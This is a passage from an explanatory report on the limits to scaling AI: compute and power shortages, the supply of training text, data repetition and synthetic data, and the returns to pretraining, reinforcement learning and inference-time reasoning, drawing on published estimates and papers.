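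Demand has grown very quickly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough servers. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If a company orders enough for threefold growth and demand grows tenfold, it can serve only 30% of requests, and more chips may take a year or longer to arrive. If demand hardly grows, the company has to pay for idle chips.

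In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce. They assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, and they made up 40% of the world's AI computing power. Emberson and Sevilla applied a version of the roofline formula to each kind of request, then adjusted the results to match 111 tests on real hardware. The adjustment implied that the chips reach about 65% of their top arithmetic speed and 30% of their top memory bandwidth.

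They found that supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Their estimates of current demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. If both trends continued from the same date, demand would overtake the supply from these chips after:

| Input tokens for each 1,000 of output | Supply (output tokens per second) | Low estimate of demand | High estimate of demand |
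| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

Supply is much lower for long prompts because of the extra work and memory traffic that attention needs.

The estimates of demand are much less reliable than those of supply. The high estimate assumes that about 14 million software engineers each use $300 worth of tokens a day, the full allowance of some Apple engineers. The low estimate uses the average at Meta. *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, in The Economist, describes a craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which engineers compete to use the most tokens, so some of this use may not be worth its full price. The tenfold growth figure is based on token totals that combine large and small models. If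 small models account for most of the increase, demand for computing power has grown more slowly than the number of tokens. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge these problems.

Still, there are other signs of a shortage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* reports that the rental price of Nvidia chips had risen by about 48% in a few months, even though supply was growing. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free up chips for its main services. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and supply could not keep up for long.

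A finding from November 2026 suggests that the gap between capacity and demand is smaller than raw computing power implies. Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also includes memory and the links between chips, which often limit this kind of work. The average unit of compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold growth is higher than the 3.4-fold growth that Emberson and Sevilla had estimated, but still less than half the tenfold growth they estimated for demand.

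A shortage of this kind raises prices and forces companies to ration access, but it doesn't necessarily make AI worse for ordinary users. Emberson and Sevilla expect many of them to switch to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to soon match today's best. The largest models would go to customers with the most valuable uses, such as programming. The effect on training depends on whether a company earns more from serving another customer today than it expects to earn from a better model next year.

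### Competing claims about the scarcest input

People in the industry disagree about which input is scarcest, and many of them have a financial interest in the answer. The Information names capital as the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies need large sums to buy the AI chips they rent out, so they would benefit if investors lent more freely. As evidence, the article cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. New Carlisle cost about $32 billion per gigawatt.

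Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, emphasises power as a constraint when introducing its own benchmark of how many agents a system can run per megawatt. Krohn cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that power shortages will restrict 40% of AI data centres by 2027. The investment firm Apollo (2026) argues that demand is outgrowing supply and that bottlenecks are appearing in several places. Apollo may be right, but a firm that wanted clients to invest in more capacity would argue the same.

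Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects memory and processors to be the main limits by 2030. His firm sells research on chip supply, so it benefits when clients worry about chips. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a third-party summary of his views, he thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. His figure has some precedent, since the country added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010.

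Whether 20 GW a year is enough depends on how fast chip production grows. Records for single sites imply that computing power per watt has been rising by about 43% a year. If that trend continued and world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, AI would need about 1.8 times as much power each year. Starting from 7 GW in January 2026, the United States would need roughly 20 GW of new supply for AI during 2028 and 36 GW during 2029. Patel's 20 GW a year would therefore be enough only until about 2028, even if AI took all of it. After that, power would limit AI's growth unless a shortage of memory or wafers had already slowed chip production, as Patel expects.

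## Data and the returns to pretraining

A company with enough chips and power for a run of 2e29 FLOP would still need enough training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run takes about 820 trillion tokens, which, according to one estimate below, is more text than search engines can reach. The company would also have to believe that the result was worth the money, and each further improvement in pretraining takes more compute than the last.

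### The scaling law

Developers track pretraining by its loss. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over a large text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

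loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what follows. For example, a story's first line may not determine the hero's name. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited training text. A and B scale these two terms, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

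The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's software had stopped searching too early, and rounding made the error worse. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20:

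loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

If we start from Chinchilla and twice make both the model and the text ten times larger, we get:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7e10 | 1.4e12 | 5.9e23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 7e11 | 1.4e13 | 5.9e25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7e12 | 1.4e14 | 5.9e27 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

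The first hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. The next hundredfold increase cuts it by the same proportion, but the loss falls by 0.039 instead of 0.088.

In the last row, the reducible loss is 0.03, the same as the standard error of E, so the formula can't be used to determine how close such a model would be to the floor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions get worse as they are extrapolated to more compute. The floor depends on the text. Among the fits in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), E is 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories, and 2.40 for the web-based RedPajama. E measures how unpredictable a collection of text is, so it isn't a limit on intelligence.

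### What a lower loss is worth

Between the first two rows of the table, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 15.2%. At the floor it would be only 16.2%. These small average gains don't show which tokens improved, which matters because most words in a proof are easy to predict, while a few depend on following the argument.

Chinchilla shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher with a similar amount of compute, but with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

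The relationship between loss and test scores is loose, though. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in training that lowered a small model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose by 10.2 points and its score on a science quiz rose by 2.2, but two of the eight measures didn't improve. Small models often score close to chance on such tests, so the BoolQ gain may be partly luck.

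On long tasks, a small gain in accuracy can make a model much more useful. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete at the same odds, and a customer may pay far more than twice as much for an assistant that can finish a whole project.

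Usefulness may still not grow as fast as compute. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. The loss curve alone can't show which will happen, because a further fall in loss might come from better reasoning or from better recall of facts such as football scores.

### The data wall

When developers scale the model and the text together, the text they need grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, they therefore need about 2.2 times as much text each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year. The data wall is the point at which the largest training runs would need more human text than exists.

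Before Hoffmann's paper, the standard advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to use 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. If that advice had been right, the limit on training data would be much further away.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024, estimated how much text there is. For the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach, they multiplied about 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes of text per page and divided by four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. Their other estimates were:

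| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | – |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | – |

Much of this text is spam or duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but that developers can use it several times. For example, using a fifth of 510 trillion tokens four times amounts to roughly 400 trillion tokens. They expected the largest training runs to need that much around 2028 (range 2026 to 2032), when those runs would use about 5e28 FLOP. If developers train smaller models on more text, the date comes about a year earlier.

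Epoch AI's original forecast was gloomier. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) projected that high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, would run out in 2024. Lower-quality text would last until 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection method, and images until about 2039 or 2046. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* attributes its later date for text to findings that carefully filtered web pages work as well as curated collections and that models can learn from the same text more than once. The 2024 date still circulated. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported on headlines that text could run out that year, but the leader of the Stanford study behind them expected no real shortage before the end of the decade.

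Others think the supply of training text has already run out. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports Elon Musk's claim that this happened "basically last year". Published dataset sizes suggest that both sides could be partly right. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. If 10–40% of Common Crawl is good text, it contains 13 to 52 trillion such tokens, so developers may well have used most of the good text that is easy to download. But the indexed web is about four times larger than Common Crawl, and training on the same text more than once multiplies the effective supply from both. If datasets grew from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens at 2.4-fold a year, the long-run rate that Villalobos and colleagues found, they would reach 400 trillion in early 2028.

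Web data is also getting harder to access. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, describes a sharp increase in the number of sites that block AI companies' crawlers. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 report in the Chinese trade press, describes some AI companies ordering up to a million used books at a time. A million books of 100,000 words each contain only about 0.13 trillion tokens, so they can add quality and variety but hardly any volume.

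Paying people to write more would be an expensive way to make up the shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Social media and private messages contain far more text, but using all of it would postpone running out of data by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate privacy.

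### Repeating the data

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with more than 400 training runs. They gave one model with 8.7 billion parameters 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size 44 billion tokens four times over. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They summarised the results in a formula:

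effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. For a stock of 100 trillion tokens, this gives:

| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 372 trillion |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,048 trillion |
| 40 | 4,000 trillion | 1,489 trillion |
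| No limit | – | 1,600 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but the returns fade quickly after about 16 passes. The forecast that training text will run out around 2028 already allows for several passes, so we can't count this gain again.

The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because it assumes that more passes never do harm. In practice a model eventually memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs but excluded most of them from the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it back by adding a penalty to Hoffmann's formula, the simplest version of which is

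P × R × N/U

where P is a constant that they fit to the data. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it is larger for a big model with little text. This reverses a piece of earlier advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes. With 500 million different tokens and 2e19 FLOP, their formula leads to a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one leads to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model reached a loss of 2.88 against 2.96.

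### Spending compute to save data

Developers can also reduce overfitting with stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and makes it harder for a model to store individual passages. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how far such methods could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model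 of any size.

The ordinary method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match all of these techniques combined, even with unlimited compute. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of compute, but a single small model that learned from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit. The gains also carried over to benchmarks. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method trained on 73 billion.

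Other approaches offer smaller gains, and some of them overlap:

- Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into scarce text could double the effective number of tokens, even for tests that contained no code.
- Xu and colleagues hid random words in part of the input during training. This was worth about 1.3 times as much text on top of strong weight decay.
- *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models, in which many connections are switched off, make better use of repeated text.
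- *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses cases where only one source is scarce, and cites evidence that good text in one language can partly replace text in another.

Some apparent gains disappear under a fairer comparison. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order, had seemed to learn much more from scarce text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. But strong weight decay brought the two losses to 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

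Xu and colleagues also found that Hoffmann's formula is inaccurate when training text is scarce. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that a shortage of text raises a large model's loss by exactly as much as a small one's. In their experiments, the large model's loss rose more. A developer who relied on the formula would overestimate how well a huge model would perform when trained on limited text.

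All of these experiments were tiny. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion unique tokens, about 6,000 times fewer than Qwen3. Kim and colleagues' fits predict that the gains will persist with more text, but nobody has published a test near Qwen3's scale. The methods also use much more compute per token, so they help only companies with spare chips.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can write their own training text in enormous quantities. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report from 2024 that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A model trained on such text may repeat its errors and fail to learn what it leaves out.

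In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of training on model-generated text. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. They called this degradation model collapse.

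When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare topics disappear first, and the losses accumulate. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model will never mention the disease, and neither will its successors.

But the experiment threw away nearly all the human text, which no developer has a reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was minor. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the original data and added every generation's output to it. In their tests on language, images and molecules, models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. They also proved a version of this for linear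 regression, a much simpler kind of model, where the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data is replaced but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if it accumulates.

The web is more like the second experiment, since old pages mostly stay available when AI-written ones appear. But accumulation means that each generation of models trains on a larger dataset. If a developer can't afford that, human text will make up a shrinking share of their training data unless they select for it.

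Avoiding collapse is also easier than getting past the data wall, which requires synthetic text that makes models better. Gerstgrasser's models only stayed about as good as the first generation. There is some evidence that synthetic text can improve a model. Kim and colleagues trained a model to learn from another of the same size and design, and the student ended up with a lower loss than the teacher.

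Training on generated data has succeeded most clearly in fields where a program can check the output. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad problems from synthetic proofs alone, and AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The checker adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts were right. No comparable program can check a history essay, so it isn't clear how far the method extends.

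### Images, video and interaction

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images and video amount to the equivalent of 1,650 trillion text tokens. Adding them to the indexed web would make the raw stock about four times larger and, with data use growing 2.4-fold a year, delay running out by roughly 20 months. This assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text, but a video of traffic, for example, probably does little to improve a model's algebra. Scientific data such as genome sequences are far more plentiful, but it is even less clear how much they would improve a general model.

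Interaction can keep supplying new data, because each time an AI agent tries to fix a program or run an experiment, it gets a result from the world. Genewein and colleagues think that this kind of data may get developers past the data wall relatively smoothly. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that models can generate as much text as anyone wants, and that the scarce input is independent evidence of whether the text is true. They propose commercial transactions as a source, because a payment has a definite outcome. Both work for Alibaba, which runs marketplaces for such transactions, and their paper reports no experiments. Still, their claim about scarcity fits the record of synthetic data, which has worked best where it is easy to check.

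### Has pretraining stalled?

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and many users found it disappointing. OpenAI didn't publish the model's training compute, but Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times more pretraining compute, which would put GPT-4.5 near 2e26 FLOP.

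By the corrected formula, ten times the compute should cut the reducible loss by about a third, so the scaling law predicts a visible but modest improvement. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 scored 71% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 54% for GPT-4o, the company's previous general model, and 37% on a mathematics competition, up from 9%. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 80% and 87% on the same tests.

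GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens and withdrew it from its developer service within months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost $10 for the same amount. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because improving a smaller model after pretraining was a better use of limited time and chips. Grok 4 is not a clear exception. xAI described its reinforcement learning as comparable in size to its pretraining, so the pretraining may have used only about half of the model's 5e26 FLOP, little more than GPT-4.5's.

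Pretraining compute at the leading companies therefore seems to have levelled off for a while in 2025. Physical limits are a poor explanation, because the stock of text could support a run of about 5e28 FLOP, some 250 times GPT-4.5's presumed size, and data centres kept growing. A broken scaling law would also explain it, but nobody has published a large run, trained on enough good text, whose loss came out well above the prediction. The companies appear to have chosen not to keep enlarging their pretraining runs, which suggests that they expected a better return from spending the next dollar elsewhere.

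Developers have disclosed too little about their 2026 models to show whether pretraining has started growing again. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that it would. A company can increase a small budget for later training tenfold at little cost, but after a few such increases, that training uses as much compute as pretraining and is no longer cheaper to expand.

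## Returns to reinforcement learning and thinking time

In 2025, developers put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before they answer. Both methods raised test scores quickly. Whether these methods can keep doing so depends on how much a model learns from each attempt and on whether developers can find enough tasks that a computer can grade.

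### Learning from a pass or a fail

Most of this training uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a piece of code with a set of tests. The grader gives an attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A widely used method called GRPO then works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. The grader scores each attempt.
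3. The computer subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores.
4. It shifts the parameters so that every token in an attempt with a positive result becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative result becomes less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same weight, including any mistakes that the model later corrected. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems that are hardest for it.

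### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures how much a pass-or-fail score can tell the model. If an attempt passes with probability p, its score carries on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Chance of passing | Information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
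| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where a model learns something from every token. He estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of a pretraining run. Reinforcement learning gave early reasoning models at most 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and an agent working on a long software task may generate a million tokens before it gets one bit. By these figures, reinforcement learning supplies between 30,000 and 3 million times less information per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that its tokens also take longer to produce, because memory bandwidth limits text generation.

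Developers can keep the score informative by choosing problems of the right difficulty. For example, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped each problem once their model solved it at least 90% of the time. Developers can also give partial credit. A score that counts how many of ten tests a program passed has 11 possible values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits.

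Neither remedy can make up a factor of 30,000, but some bits are worth far more than others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. Picking the best of eight trained models therefore conveys at most three bits, yet it could mean getting an excellent model instead of a useless one. Ord accepts this and notes that much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, has very little value. If only the number of bits mattered, it would be hard to explain why o3-mini beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a mathematics competition.

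Ord suspects that the shortage of information will make models narrower instead of weaker, because they will improve mainly on the kinds of task they practise. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The experiment doesn't show that a lack of information was the cause.

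### The measured curves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They fitted this curve to the share of attempts at the held-back problems that passed:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

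R₀ is the starting score, C is the training compute and A is the ceiling on the score. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For Khatri and colleagues' best method, B was about 2 in one set of tests. With that value, the model makes 10% of its gain by a third of C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, so most of the compute goes into the last 10% of the gain.

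A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched the scores up to 100,000 hours. The best method had a ceiling of 0.61, so more training of the same kind would never raise the model's average score above about 61%. Ceilings from repeated runs differed by around 0.02.

This ceiling applies only to one model, method and set of problems. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches also raised it, as did letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although both changes slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who reaches a ceiling can start again from a better pretrained model, but has to pay for that model first.

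It is hard to tell in advance how close a ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues fitted their Qwen runs with the same curve and with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both matched the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

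### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

The largest companies publish very little about how their models' performance scales with compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* relies mainly on two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model, which show results on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times as much compute. The training curve for o3, o1's successor, roughly matches this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

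Ord argues that these poor returns didn't matter while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, as it apparently did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which no company could afford. Writing in November 2025, he expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up cheaply.

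Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and that Ord read his slopes from only a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make its reinforcement learning efficient when it cost so little. Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

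Both objections weaken the figure of 10,000, but Ord's point about the budget doesn't depend on that figure. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of total compute, it can't grow much faster than the total. The mathematical results of 2026 show that reasoning kept improving after GPT-5. Since the companies haven't disclosed how much training went into those results, outsiders can't tell whether the returns improved or the companies trained more.

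### Does the training add new abilities?

A high score after reinforcement learning could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

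The trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 questions that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They concluded that the training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create it.

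Training can raise a model's average score while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, X and Y, in 5% of attempts. Training raises X to 50% but lowers Y to 0.1%, because it discourages an approach that only Y needs. The average success rate per attempt rises from 5% to about 25%. Over 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model has less than a 10% chance of solving Y.

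Later experiments found that the range can also grow. On BoxNet, a synthetic task that the base model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training raised Qwen's score from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts. On mathematics, the score for 1,024 attempts usually fell. When they sorted the solutions by strategy, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 attempts by the base model. But 16 attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 72% of the time.

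A little outside help seems to extend the range more reliably. Cai and colleagues let a model try each problem up to 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They then gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, five small models on average solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than their base versions. With reinforcement learning alone, they solved 0.5 points fewer than the base versions. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model, with no stronger teacher, could do the same.

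Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or makes it use existing ones more reliably matters less for long tasks. If a project takes ten steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it will finish one project in ten billion. Training that raises each step to 90% raises the chance of finishing to 35%, even if the model has learned no new kind of step. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning has let models complete long tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

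### Repeated sampling and search

Besides writing a longer chain of thought, a finished model can use more inference compute by making many separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, all the attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%.

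| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real results are usually worse than the formula predicts if p is an average over many problems. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the others. Its average is 1%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it would solve only 43% of them.

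When a model makes many attempts at a question, a right answer among them is useful only if a person or program can recognise it. A program can do this for a formal proof or for code with thorough tests. For other questions, developers often take the most common answer, but this fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, for example when it appears in 5% of attempts and the right one in 1%.

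An imperfect grader limits how often accepted answers are right, and extra attempts can't raise that limit. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If only 1% of attempts are right, it accepts almost equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A thousand more attempts would produce more accepted answers, but about half of them would still be wrong.

Search methods save compute by checking partial answers. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries. With a checker that can judge each step on its own, the model needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. But the checker must be able to judge whether an unfinished answer is on the right track, and for most work that is harder to build than a checker that judges the result.

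### Will thinking stay expensive?

Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises scores from 20% to 80% on several reasoning tests, or about 30 points per tenfold increase, though scores on some tests level off earlier. He also compares two Claude models from before and after reasoning training. The training alone gave a modest boost, and the larger gain came from the reasoning model's ability to make use of about 30 times as many tokens.

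He argues that such gains are much more expensive to use, because a company pays for the longer reasoning every time a customer asks a hard question. If most future gains need longer reasoning, the cost of running the best models will rise by orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often need long outputs, but says the cost of any given ability falls quickly because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, later models reason more concisely, and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the price of reaching fixed scores in reasoning,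 mathematics and science falls 13-fold a year.

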